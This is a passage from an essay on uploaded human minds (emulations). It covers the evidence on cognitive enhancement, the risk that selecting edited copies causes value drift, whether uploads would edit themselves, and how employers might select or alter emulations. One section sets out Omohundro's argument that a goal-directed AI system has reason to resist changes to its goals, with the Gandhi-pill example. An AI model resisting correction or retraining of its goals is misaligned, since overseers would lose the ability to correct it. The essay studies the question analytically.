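Hanson shows that Smigrodzki hasn't proved the brain is less tangled than old software, but he doesn't prove that it is as tangled. When the physicist Richard Jones doubted that familiar design principles apply to brains, Hanson answered, in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, that brain scientists think they do. That supports comparing brains with software but doesn't settle whether they are equally tangled. Another of Hanson's views supports the other side. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks that language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements and not from a clear difference in architecture. On that view, a few tweaks made an enormous difference at least once. Evolution took a very long time to find them, and nobody knows how many more there are.

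### What drugs do for healthy people

Drug trials give some direct evidence about the simplest tweaks. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of three stimulants in people who were not sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no reliable effect. The largest improvement was 0.43, for methylphenidate on tests of recall. On a memory test with a standard deviation of 15, those three gains would be about 2, 3 and 6 points. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which covered 19 placebo-controlled trials of single doses, found an overall effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

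These averages may be too low. In PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), researchers who had reviewed the modafinil trials warned of a ceiling effect, in which healthy people do so well on simple tests without the drug that they have little room to improve. When the reviewers accounted for this, the benefits looked stronger in attention, planning, learning and memory. Pooling easy tests with hard ones could hide such a pattern, though a large general improvement would probably still have shown up in the pooled results.

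The maker of Joan's upload should be able to improve on what drugs can do. A pill travels through the whole body, so its chemists have to consider side effects in the heart and liver, while the maker could change dopamine's effect in just one region of the model. Drug trials also report averages for groups of people, some of whom may have got worse, whereas the maker could try 50 settings on copies of the same saved state and choose the one that suited Joan's upload. However, modafinil is best known for keeping tired people awake, which wouldn't help an upload that can always start rested. The trials make small gains plausible but give little reason to expect large ones.

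### Searching for a better variant

Suppose the maker creates 100 copies of Joan's upload, gives each a different small change, tests each once and keeps the one with the highest score. If the effects of the changes follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of all the copies. Testing 10,000 copies, 100 times as many, raises that margin by only about half, to about 3.9 standard deviations.

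The winner's real ability will be less impressive, because it is the variant most likely to have been lucky on the day or to have a knack for that particular test. If test scores have a correlation r with real ability, then

expected real gain = r × m(n) × s,

where m(n) is the winner's expected lead among n variants, in standard deviations, and s is the standard deviation of the changes' real effects. With a correlation of 0.5, half the apparent gain disappears.

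This gain is relative to the average variant, which may well be worse than the unaltered upload. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. All figures in the table are in standard deviations and are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5. The last two columns compare the winner with the unaltered upload.

| Variants tested | Winner's score above the average variant | Real gain over the average variant | Real change if the average edit costs 1 | Real change if the average edit costs 2 |
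|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | −0.23 | −1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | +0.62 | −0.38 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | +0.93 | −0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | +1.43 | +0.43 |

Suppose one standard deviation is five points on Joan's memory test. If the average edit lowers memory by five points, a search through 10,000 variants yields a real improvement of between four and five points. If the average edit lowers it by ten, the highest-scoring variant will score about nine points higher than the unaltered upload, but its real memory will be very slightly worse. The maker would then have good reason to believe, wrongly, that the search had succeeded.

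Improving the test could help more than testing more variants. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.77 would help as much as going from 100 variants to 10,000. Repeating the test on each variant would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't help if the test measured the wrong thing. For example, a copy that excels at remembering lists of words may be no better at remembering whom it met last night.

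Shulman imagines a search in rounds. In each round, the maker uses the best performers as templates for the next generation and deletes the rest to free the computers. The maker also tests different ways of teaching the copies. Shulman expects some discoveries to work only on the person they came from and others to work on unrelated emulations. If each round added a gain like the one in the table, the total could become very large. But the easy improvements might run out, and changes that help separately might conflict when combined.

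The figures also depend on the bell curve being right at its far end, where nobody has any data. If no small change can improve Joan's memory by more than three points, none of the million copies will improve by more than that. And if the copies are conscious, the maker will have created thousands of people with damaged minds to find the best one.

### Why most changes would do harm

The biologist Ronald Fisher used a geometric argument about mutations that also applies here. Treat every adjustable setting in the brain as a dimension, and imagine the best possible combination as a point at some distance d from Joan's. A random change of size s is an improvement only if it ends closer to that point. With n settings, the chance of this is roughly

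1 − Φ(s√n / 2d),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. For 10,000 settings, a step a thousandth of the way to the best point has a 48 per cent chance of helping. A step a hundredth of the way has a 31 per cent chance, and for a step a tenth of the way the chance is about one in 3.5 million. Very small changes often help, but only a little, and large random ones are nearly always harmful. Real brains don't have a single best point or settings that all matter equally, so these numbers are only illustrative.

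Someone might reply that brains cope well with disturbance. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* mentions strokes, after which people lose some abilities but seldom all of them. Hanson also describes brains as robust to local damage, perhaps because they have spare capacity.

But evolution could prepare brains only for disturbances that animals actually met, such as injury, ageing and hunger. No animal ever had the receptor count on all its neurons changed overnight. Spare capacity helps when one area fails and its neighbours are healthy, but not when the same change affects them all. Changing a single setting can have a large effect. When Minnick and colleagues weakened one class of synapse in their model fly, most of the memory cells that had been responding went quiet. That correction brought the model closer to a real fly, but a similar change to an already accurate model could make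 it less accurate by just as much.

Living neurons partly compensate for unusual input by becoming more or less sensitive. A faithful emulation would copy this, which might protect Joan's upload from some bad edits but also cancel some good ones.

### When the search changes what the upload wants

A memory test doesn't measure values such as kindness. If the maker keeps whichever copy scores best without checking its values, repeated rounds could cause value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about. Many edits would affect both memory and values. Dopamine, for example, plays a part in working memory and in motivation. A copy might score higher because it had come to care more about tests than about its family, and the maker would record this as a better memory.

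The formula for the search gives a rough estimate of the problem's size. Suppose edits that raise the test score also tend to make the upload less generous, with a correlation of only 0.2. Choosing the best of 100 edits then reduces generosity by about half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation is the spread in single edits' effects on generosity. After 25 rounds, the reduction is about 12.5 standard deviations. If there were no correlation, each winning edit would still change generosity at random. These changes would partly cancel out, leaving a typical shift of about five standard deviations in either direction after 25 rounds.

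One edit might change Joan's generosity too little for her oldest friend to notice. If testers compare each winner only with the previous one, they could approve all 25 rounds and end up with someone her friend would hardly recognize. They should compare every version with the unedited upload, and test more than the ability they are trying to improve.

Shulman thinks makers could learn a lot about a copy's loyalties by testing it exhaustively, putting it in staged situations and observing its software directly. They could also keep restarting it from a saved state, so that experience had no time to change its values. But restarting doesn't undo changes introduced by the edit itself, and testers can check only the values they think of. They may also be rushed. Shulman warns that competition could force people to adopt changes that raise productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values.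 Salamon, who is generally hopeful about emulation, says that once people start editing, brains "can become inhuman fast".

### Why evolution has not already done it

*The Wisdom of Nature*, by Bostrom and Sandberg, offers a way to judge proposed enhancements before anyone tries them. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that people who interfere with complex evolved systems they don't understand often fail or make things worse. Anyone proposing a change should therefore be able to explain why humans haven't already evolved it if it is such an improvement. *Evolution heuristic* lists three kinds of answer: the tradeoffs have changed, evolution selected for something other than what we value, or evolution could not have made the change.

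Moving a brain into software changes many tradeoffs. Joan's brain had to fit inside a skull that could pass through a birth canal, and it had to run on the food her ancestors could find. Neither limit applies to her upload. A larger or more active memory system might not have been worthwhile for a forager but could be for the upload. Somebody has to pay for the extra computing, though the price may fall as computers improve.

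Joan's anxiety shows how the traits natural selection favours can differ from the ones a person values. Selection favoured people who left descendants, whether or not they enjoyed their lives. Constant worry may have kept some of Joan's ancestors alive, but that is no evidence that she would be worse off by her own standards if she were calmer. She might still want to keep enough anxiety to take precautions, such as checking that the gas is off.

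Other changes were impossible for evolution. Each step had to build on existing brains and work well enough for the animals to reproduce, and evolution could never copy a tested adult brain or install a finished calculator. An engineer could do both with an upload.

Some mental limits would probably remain after uploading. Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, until after a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. He attributes this to experience, so replacing the cells with software would not prevent it. Forgetting may also persist. If Joan forgets names partly because many memories share the same synapses, a perfect copy of her brain will forget them too unless someone adds synapses or reorganizes the memories.

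The heuristic also helps explain the drug trials. A few mutations could produce a small increase in dopamine's effect throughout the brain, so if this made people much cleverer with few drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, repeat the warning that such interventions often backfire. The heuristic favours changes that biology couldn't make or couldn't sustain, such as a much larger memory or a direct link to a computer. These mostly require a detailed understanding of the brain, which is a problem for Joan's maker.

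## Would uploaded people choose to change themselves?

Suppose Joan's upload owns the computer it runs on and controls its own settings. Even if engineers only ever manage modest tweaks, it would have choices no living person has had. For example, it could turn down its anxiety at breakfast and turn it up again by noon. People who write about uploading mostly expect uploads to use such controls. But there are good arguments that a sensible mind would leave some of them alone, especially those that affect what it cares about.

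### What an upload would gain

The most obvious reason to change would be to relieve suffering. Many people with Joan's troubles already take drugs that alter their brain chemistry. About 13 per cent of American adults took antidepressants in a given month between 2015 and 2018, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those drugs take weeks to work, whereas an upload could try a setting for an afternoon. An upload would also have less use for pain, which makes a living person rest a broken ankle. But worrying may be part of why Joan rings her friends when they are ill, so an upload that removed its anxiety completely could lose something it valued.

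A better memory carries less risk of that kind. Joan wants to remember names, and doing so wouldn't conflict with anything else she wants. An upload might also need a better memory to keep track of centuries of life.

Another reason is that everyone else may be improving. The philosopher Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely. People might replace it piece by piece, or upload first and then enhance the result. This doesn't show that everyone would try to keep up. Chalmers would happily upload gradually if the alternative were "an increasingly slow biological embodiment", though his body would become slower only in comparison with its competitors. The same pressure would continue after uploading, because an exact copy of Joan would be slow compared with improved uploads.

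Editing could become common even if only a few uploads accept it at first. Hanson argued in 1994 that fast, cheap copying might make natural selection a powerful influence on human values again. Suppose one upload in 100 accepts an edit, and the edited uploads then multiply 10 per cent faster each year than the rest. Even if nobody changed their mind about editing, edited uploads would be the majority after about 48 years, or after about 11 years if they multiplied 50 per cent faster.

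Nicole Olson, a transhumanist writer, expects uploading to change people's values in other ways. Her chapter "The Values and Directions of Uploaded Minds", in Blackford and Broderick's *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), treats uploading as a tipping point where uploads could leap to higher motivations, stop valuing whole classes of things and start valuing new ones. An upload that never needs food, for example, might lose interest in cooking. This kind of change is plausible for things people value as a means to something else. But Joan may like Sunday lunch mainly for the company, and her upload would still have that reason to go.

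### Who would volunteer?

The first people to be uploaded would probably not be typical. In his introduction to the same collection, Damien Broderick writes that "the initial goal of uploaders would be to emulate and enhance the brain". He concedes that many proponents dislike the body's limitations, but says others simply want more life. Much of the enthusiasm for uploading comes from transhumanism, which *The Desire to Upload* (2023), a theology dissertation, describes as a movement for radically changing the human condition through technology. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* quotes the Transhumanist FAQ, which lists "enhanced uploads" among the forms posthumans might take. A volunteer from this movement may well have decided on improvements before being scanned.

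Volunteers would also tend to be people who expect to survive uploading. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, of whom 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent towards a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter, 67 per cent of the psychological group called this survival, compared with 12 per cent of the biological group. If uploading attracted only philosophers who thought they would survive the teletransporter, the psychological group would outnumber the biological one by about 11 to one instead of two to one.

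Volunteers who think a person consists of memories and character would probably be relaxed about a new body, but they have more reason than most people to be careful about editing their memories and character.

People also have different reasons for uploading. Blackford (2010), in *Survival Beyond the Flesh*, is rather sceptical of uploading and supposes he would do it to live longer and gain some advantages. Joan agreed to her scan while her memory was failing, and she may mostly want more of the life she had. Joe Strout, in *Practical Implications of Mind Uploading*, expects changes to people's bodies, surroundings and capabilities, but concludes that "we will still be human". Someone who uploads with that expectation might repair their memory and change little else.

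### Why an agent protects its goals

The best-known argument for restraint comes from work on artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Such a system will do better for the rest of its existence if it makes itself learn faster, but if it accidentally changes its goal, it may do badly by its current goal for just as long. It therefore has good reason to understand itself in detail before changing anything. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books but could end up burning them if a malicious suggestion changed its goal.

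The argument can be put more exactly. Let U measure how good an outcome is by the agent's present goals. The agent should accept an edit only if

E[U | edit] > E[U | no edit],

where E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Suppose the edit replaces U with different goals and changes nothing else. The agent will then work towards the new goals, and it can't expect to achieve more of U than an equally able agent that is still trying to. It may be delighted with the results afterwards, but that counts for nothing in the comparison unless U includes being delighted.

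Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, illustrates this by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. *Instrumental convergence* explains that Gandhi refuses because he knows that if he wanted to kill people, he would probably do it. The same article quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It could replace its goals only if it first proved that the new goals were useful according to the old ones.

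Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might have goals about its own stored goals, save space by deleting goals it never expects to use, or adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers. He calls the first kind of goal "very obscure", but it seems common in people. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and Joan may want to care less about what her neighbours think. Changing those desires would serve their present goals.

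The argument also doesn't rule out every edit that shifts an upload's values. Suppose an edit raises what Joan's upload can achieve by 20 per cent but cuts the share of its effort it devotes to friends by 10 per cent. Its friends would receive 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much help as before. An upload that cared only about helping them should accept the edit, even though it would then care about them slightly less.

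People's goals are also less consistent than the argument requires. Omohundro thinks that powerful systems will become more consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste a fortune travelling in circles. But Joan's upload would start with Joan's conflicting wishes. Part of her wants to be calm, and part of her thinks a responsible person ought to worry. Even if she wanted to protect her goals, she would still have to decide which of these to protect.

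### Gandhi's million dollars

In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a version of the pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. With 99 per cent of his pacifism left, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. He accepts and is then offered the same deal again.

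The original Gandhi might decide on reflection that five pills is the most he can safely take. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95 per cent of the original reluctance, so he cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't mind dropping to 90 per cent. If every version accepts a further drop of five points, Gandhi ends up as a killer, which would have horrified the man who took the first pill.

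A simple formula, which is not Alexander's, shows how this can happen. Suppose that whichever Gandhi is choosing values the next n pills at

n − n²/10

million dollars. The first term is the payment. The second is the harm from losing pacifism, which grows faster than the payment as the changes add up. Each new Gandhi measures the harm from his own position, so he starts again at zero.

| Pills so far | Original Gandhi's verdict on all of them ($m) | Original Gandhi's verdict on the next one ($m) | Current Gandhi's verdict on the next one ($m) |
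|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 4 | +2.4 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| 50 | −200 | −9.1 | +0.9 |
| 99 | −881.1 | −18.9 | +0.9 |

Each pill looks worth $900,000 to the man deciding whether to take it. By the original's standards, taking the sixth pill is a small mistake and taking all 100 is a catastrophe. Refusing the first pill would avoid this but would forgo a benefit of $2.5 million.

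Alexander proposes that Gandhi commit himself in advance. He could swear an oath to stop at five, or give his most treasured possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is partly arbitrary, but it works if everyone involved treats it as the limit. It is an example of a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because it stands out, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Gandhi has to commit early, because once he is at 95 per cent he would rather draw the line at 90.

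Joan's upload could slide in the same way without any maker pushing it. Each edit might make it a little calmer but a little less concerned about other people. But it could commit itself more effectively than Gandhi can, by saving a copy of itself before the first edit and giving that copy a veto. Someone would restart the copy from its saved state to judge each new proposal, so its standards could not drift between decisions.

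This safeguard has weaknesses. An upload that controls its own computer could delete the saved copy, so a friend or an institution would have to keep it. After 50 years, the copy would know little about the life it was judging. And if Joan had a prejudice at the time of the scan, the copy would defend it along with her kindness. I still expect a veto to do more good than harm for edits that affect what an upload cares about, but it seems excessive for a small boost to memory for names.

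### Choosing what to want

Gandhi knows what the first pill would do to him, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices where people can't know this. She imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they now judge it as vampires do. She can't find out what it's like without becoming one, which would also change what she wants.

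We usually choose by imagining how each option would turn out and asking which we would prefer. Paul says this method fails for experiences that both teach us something we could not have learned in any other way and change our preferences. The chooser can't imagine one of the outcomes, and doesn't know whether to use her present preferences or her later ones. Paul thinks people face this problem when they decide whether to have a first child. She suggests that they could choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

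Turning Joan's anxiety down a little probably isn't transformative in this sense, since she has had calm days and knows what they are like. Perfect recall of every conversation, a new sense, or a direct link to another mind might be transformative. The problem is therefore most serious for changes like these, which are the ones enthusiasts find most exciting.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against such changes in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what humans can now do. People value many activities in ways that depend on human limits. For example, Joan might be proud of learning Portuguese because it's hard, but an upload that learned it in a second would have much less to be proud of. Agar also argues that a change may be irreversible even if the technology to reverse it exists. Someone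 who had good reason to refuse the change may, once changed, have no reason by their new standards to go back.

Agar has another argument, "Searle's Wager", against uploading itself. It is modelled on Pascal's wager about God and named after John Searle, the philosopher who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. If Searle is right, anyone who undergoes a destructive scan dies. If he is wrong, they live on, but Agar thinks this would be little better than staying biological, and possibly worse. Suppose that living as an upload is worth 5 per cent more than staying biological, and that dying is worth nothing. Uploading is then a good bet only if the chance that Searle is right is below about 5 per cent. But if living as an upload is worth ten times as much as staying biological, uploading is a good bet at any chance below 90 per cent. The reviewer of *Intelligence Unbound*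 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders how many transhumanists would follow Agar's advice, since they may value the outcomes very differently. The wager no longer applies to Joan's upload, because the scan has already happened and refusing improvements wouldn't undo it.

One reply to Paul and Agar is that people already change their values on purpose. They have children, join religious orders and go into therapy, and we don't think all of them irrational. This shows that someone can reasonably choose to become a person who wants different things, but not that any particular edit is wise. Parenthood changes people gradually, and they can watch other parents for years beforehand, whereas the first upload to give itself a new motive would have no earlier case to observe.

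A better reply is that an upload can be copied and backed up. Joan's upload could run an edited copy for a month and talk to it before deciding. It would learn whether the copy still rang its friends and whether it had become boring or cruel. Would-be parents don't have evidence that good. If the upload edited itself directly, it could save its current state first and return to it later.

But going back would erase the month, unless someone found a way to keep the memories without the edit. The edited version might also refuse to go back, as Agar predicts, and whether its approval should count as consent is a separate problem. It would help to agree beforehand that the unedited version makes the final decision. Backups therefore work well for changes to moods and skills, where both versions can probably agree on what counts as success, but are less useful for changes to values, where they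 may disagree.

### What people say they would accept

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) report four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve various social, emotional and mental abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. Their moral views predicted whether they wanted a drug to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

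When an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they were, rather than as enhancing them, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred less fundamental changes. Joan's upload might reject an edit described as "a more relaxed personality" but accept the same edit described as "the real Joan, without the worry". People's reluctance to change fundamental traits seems to be real, but it depends partly on what they think their true selves are like.

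A larger survey shows caution about improvement in general. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a chip in the brain that would help people process information faster and more accurately. Twenty per cent said they would want one, and 78 per cent said they would not. But 64 per cent favoured using such chips to treat mental decline in old age, and 77 per cent to help paralysed people move. Most of the public would apparently support repairing Joan's memory, though they would not want their own improved.

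Research on uploading itself has mostly asked whether people approve of it. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo and colleagues gave participants a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. People who were familiar with science fiction or anxious about death were more likely to approve. People who cared a lot about purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn him. A follow-up, *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), linked approval to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. If people who approve of uploading are also more likely to volunteer, the first uploads may differ from the public in these traits, including some, such as Machiavellianism, that could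 affect everyone else.

The 2020 survey of philosophers included a question about uploading, which the 2009 survey did not. About 27 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. This suggests that many of them would refuse to upload, but it isn't evidence of how they would behave if they woke up as uploads anyway.

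### Would uploads give the same answers?

A faithful upload would begin with its original's attitudes. If Joan would refuse a pill that made her more outgoing, her upload should at first be just as likely to refuse the equivalent edit. Surveys of living people are therefore some evidence about uploads' early choices. The most useful evidence is probably the difference Riis and colleagues found between people's attitudes to enhancing memory and to enhancing social comfort.

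Uploads would face different practical risks, though. Many of those who told Pew they wouldn't want the chip may have been thinking of brain surgery, which an upload wouldn't need. An upload with a backup should also be more willing to experiment than surveys of living people suggest, at least with changes it expects to be able to judge afterwards.

People also tend to underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people reported having changed more over the past decade than people about ten years younger expected to change over the next one. Someone who says before a scan that they would never alter their personality may hold that view for a week but change their mind within ten years.

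People also tend to keep what they already have. Most say they would not plug into a machine that gave them a pleasant but illusory life. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Nearly half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives. An upload that woke up with its anxiety already reduced might keep the change, even if Joan would have refused it. Whoever sets the starting state could influence the upload's choices without forbidding anything.

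The survey evidence also gets weaker with every edit, because each edit could alter how reluctant the upload is to make more. If Joan's upload treated its anxiety first, it might also become less cautious about other edits. It would be safest to decide which changes should be subject to a veto, and who holds it, before treating the anxiety.

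## What would makers and employers want from emulations?

Joan's upload can protect its character only if it controls its own settings. But someone else may own the computer and have paid for the emulation with a particular use in mind. Someone who wants to know how Joan would react to bad news needs a different copy from someone who wants a contract drafted quickly.

### Different makers want different copies

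A scientist trying to predict a living person has the strongest reason to want fidelity. If Joan is alive and a researcher wants to know what she will do next year, the emulation has to forget names and worry as she does, and any improvement would spoil the forecast. The researcher also has to run the emulation through many possible futures, but can't cover them all. Twenty events that may or may not happen give more than a million combinations, and 10,000 runs would cover less than 1 per cent of them. But if the researcher drew 10,000 futures at random, in proportion to how likely they were, the runs would be enough to estimate the chance of Joan moving house to within about one percentage point. A scientist studying brains in general has more freedom, and may learn most from altered copies as long as there is an unaltered one for comparison.

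A family that has lost Joan wants her back as they remember her. They would probably repair her memory, and would hardly want her upload to develop the dementia that the biological Joan might have developed. They would object to changes in how she treats them, but might disagree about which changes were unwelcome. Her daughter might want her anxiety removed, while her husband might miss being asked whether he had locked the door. Because they would be comparing the upload with their memories, a flattering mistake could please them more than an accurate copy.

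Some makers might think of the emulation as a descendant. In his 1994 article, Hanson compares an upload deciding whether to make a copy with a parent deciding whether to have a child. Both consider the cost, the life the newcomer could afford and how much they want somebody like themselves around. A maker who thinks this way may be glad of some resemblance but has no reason to insist on a match, especially in traits such as anxiety that few parents hope to pass on.

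An employer wants the work. The table gives each maker's likely reaction to some possible changes.

| Change to Joan's emulation | Scientist predicting Joan | Joan's family | Maker of a descendant | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory restored to what it was at 45 | Rejects | Welcomes | Welcomes | Welcomes |
| Memory better than it ever was | Rejects | Accepts, if she still seems like Joan | Welcomes | Welcomes, if it helps the work |
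| Much less anxiety | Rejects | Divided | Welcomes | Depends on whether worry makes her careful |
| Less interest in friends and family | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | May welcome |
| Greater obedience | Rejects | Rejects | Probably rejects | Welcomes, up to a point |

The employer's column matters most if emulations become cheap, because people will make far more copies to do jobs than to replace lost relatives.

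### Would employers keep the person at all?

Some people who expect emulations to be easy to alter think employers would soon stop using copied people. Suppose a law firm runs an emulation of Joan, who drafted contracts for a living. The firm pays for computing and sells contracts, so it wants fast work, no daydreaming and no complaints. It would also like to connect the worker directly to its databases, and to switch it on and off without satisfying a regulator. An exact copy of Joan offers little of this. If emulations are malleable, the firm will alter hers, and firms that refuse to alter theirs will lose business to firms that agree. After enough alterations, the worker will stop being a copy of Joan and become a neuromorphic system, meaning a computing system that borrows the brain's structure or principles without copying any one person's brain.

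Employers would have some of these incentives. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander suggests that a firm could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to only the parts of the brain that control attention, and give a higher dose to an emulation whose mind wandered. He worries more that bosses might control their workers' reward centres, the circuits that make things feel good, and considers this worse than slavery. Hanson's book accepts part of this. It suggests that emulations might use mind tweaks to suppress their interest in sex, since sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander expects that to happen almost immediately.

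These changes might damage the general ability that the firm is paying for. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that breaks make people more productive for reasons that seem to have little to do with motivation. When people's minds wander, they find problems and opportunities they would miss while focused on the immediate task. Workers who build relationships often do better than those who only finish the next job, and love and sex help people form relationships. Hanson concludes that employers would do better to repair and repurpose the mind's existing parts than to throw them out. Alexander writes long essays on top of a full-time job, and Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress stray thoughts would make Alexander more productive.

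One such edit would abolish mental fatigue. Alexander's review quotes Hanson's figures, in which fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. Someone who works for an hour and rests for six minutes therefore produces about 88 per cent of what a tireless worker would, so the edit would raise their output by about 13 per cent. An employer can get most of that gain without the edit by replacing a tired emulation every hour with a copy from a rested saved state. That removes the breaks and keeps average performance at 97 per cent, so the edit would add only about 3 per cent. It would be worth more in jobs where the worker has to remember what happened an hour ago.

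Suppose instead that an edit makes Joan's emulation draft contracts 20 per cent faster but doubles the share containing a serious mistake, from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The firm loses money on the edit if a mistake costs more than about 14 times the fee for a contract. It might gain on routine tenancy agreements but would probably lose on company mergers. The employer argument is therefore strongest for simple, repetitive work, although a firm that wants only that kind of work has less reason to pay for a whole human brain.

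Some edits could be valuable without affecting ability. A commenter on Hanson's post imagines an emulation that does the same work with 10 per cent less processing. If computing makes up nearly all of a worker's cost, such an emulation could pay its inventors 5 per cent of its wages and still undercut everyone else. Reduced fidelity might bring similar savings, since the modeller may find some detail that the job doesn't need. For example, Joan's employer could leave out whatever lets her enjoy music and not notice a difference.

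The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from a few tweaks to a system that copies nobody. A copy of Joan with a stimulant effect and no sexual desire still remembers her childhood and drafts contracts the way she does, so it is an altered copy of one person. To make a system that copies nobody, engineers would have to redesign most of the brain or accumulate a great many changes, and neither follows from the success of a few tweaks.

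The same problem arises for anyone hoping to create a worker that can't be wronged. A reader commenting on a review at the economics website Econlib suggested that employers would keep an emulation's intellect and remove its self-awareness. Hanson replied that no one knows of a self-awareness part that could be cut out while leaving the rest working.

### How selection could replace editing

Hanson thinks employers could get much of what they want by choosing whom to copy. In his 1994 example, somebody offers to pay for a second copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The copy would have to start without her job, spouse or possessions. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living on the wages it could earn. The copy wouldn't need savings, because a lender could pay for its computer and body and collect repayments from its wages.

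Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall. Suppose five uploaded lawyers are equally good, and the lowest hourly wages at which they would agree to be copied are $50, $40, $30, $20 and $12. Once the wage falls below $50, the first lawyer makes no more copies, and the next three stop in turn as it keeps falling. The wage ends up near $12, and most lawyers are copies of the fifth. The average wage that lawyers would insist on has dropped from about $30 to close to $12, although nobody has edited a brain or persuaded anyone to accept less.

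Lenders would speed this up. The uploads most likely to repay a loan are capable people who will work hard for low pay, so investors would look for those with what Hanson calls "extreme and pliable values". Copies could also borrow to learn new trades, so the same few people would spread through the economy. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an upload, Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He later told The Jim Rutt Show that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans.

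Attitudes to death would change in the same way. A firm might offer to copy an upload for a venture that will probably fail. If it does, the copy will run out of money and lose its computer. Some uploads would refuse because they regard this as dying. Others would see it as losing a few weeks' memories, like someone who got too drunk to remember a party, so they would get the work and be copied. Hanson expects the wish for children to be among the hardest values to change, but thinks raising children would be a poor investment compared with copying adults. He also expects competition to remove spending that doesn't make workers more productive in the long run, though not to make workers as poor as possible.

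Every emulation in this story could be an exact copy, and so pass when Joan's testers compare it with its original. The population would still become very unlike humanity, because it would include copies of very few people. High fidelity therefore preserves what is peculiar to the people who are copied, but it doesn't preserve the variety of people in the world.

Selection is limited because an exact copy can't be more willing to work than the most willing person scanned, except through what it later learns. Repeated editing has no such limit. Hanson suspected in 1994 that ordinary people's values were varied and flexible enough to meet demand without drug-like changes or torture.

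This seems too optimistic about employers' restraint. Selection may delay editing, but it later gives firms more reason to pursue it. Once every lawyer is a copy of the same person, a firm can no longer gain an advantage by hiring a better one, so it has to look for better training or a better brain. Editing is also more profitable with a uniform workforce, because each edit can improve every copy. If ten million copies each do $20,000 worth of work a year, an edit that makes them all 1 per cent more productive is worth $2 billion a year.

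The model also depends on the law letting people make copies freely, and on there being too many willing uploads for them to agree to keep wages up. Hanson expected strong political opposition, and proposed taxing uploads and copies to compensate the people who would lose out. In *What if Cheap Emulations?* (Hanson, 2023), a talk for the Foresight Institute, he still described an economy centred on subsistence needs, with emulations running much faster than humans. He spoke at another of the institute's events, in Puerto Rico in 2026, and his talk had the same title as his 2016 book. He evidently hadn't abandoned the scenario, though we can't tell from the title whether he had changed his mind about selection and editing.

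### Would employers choose the most docile people?

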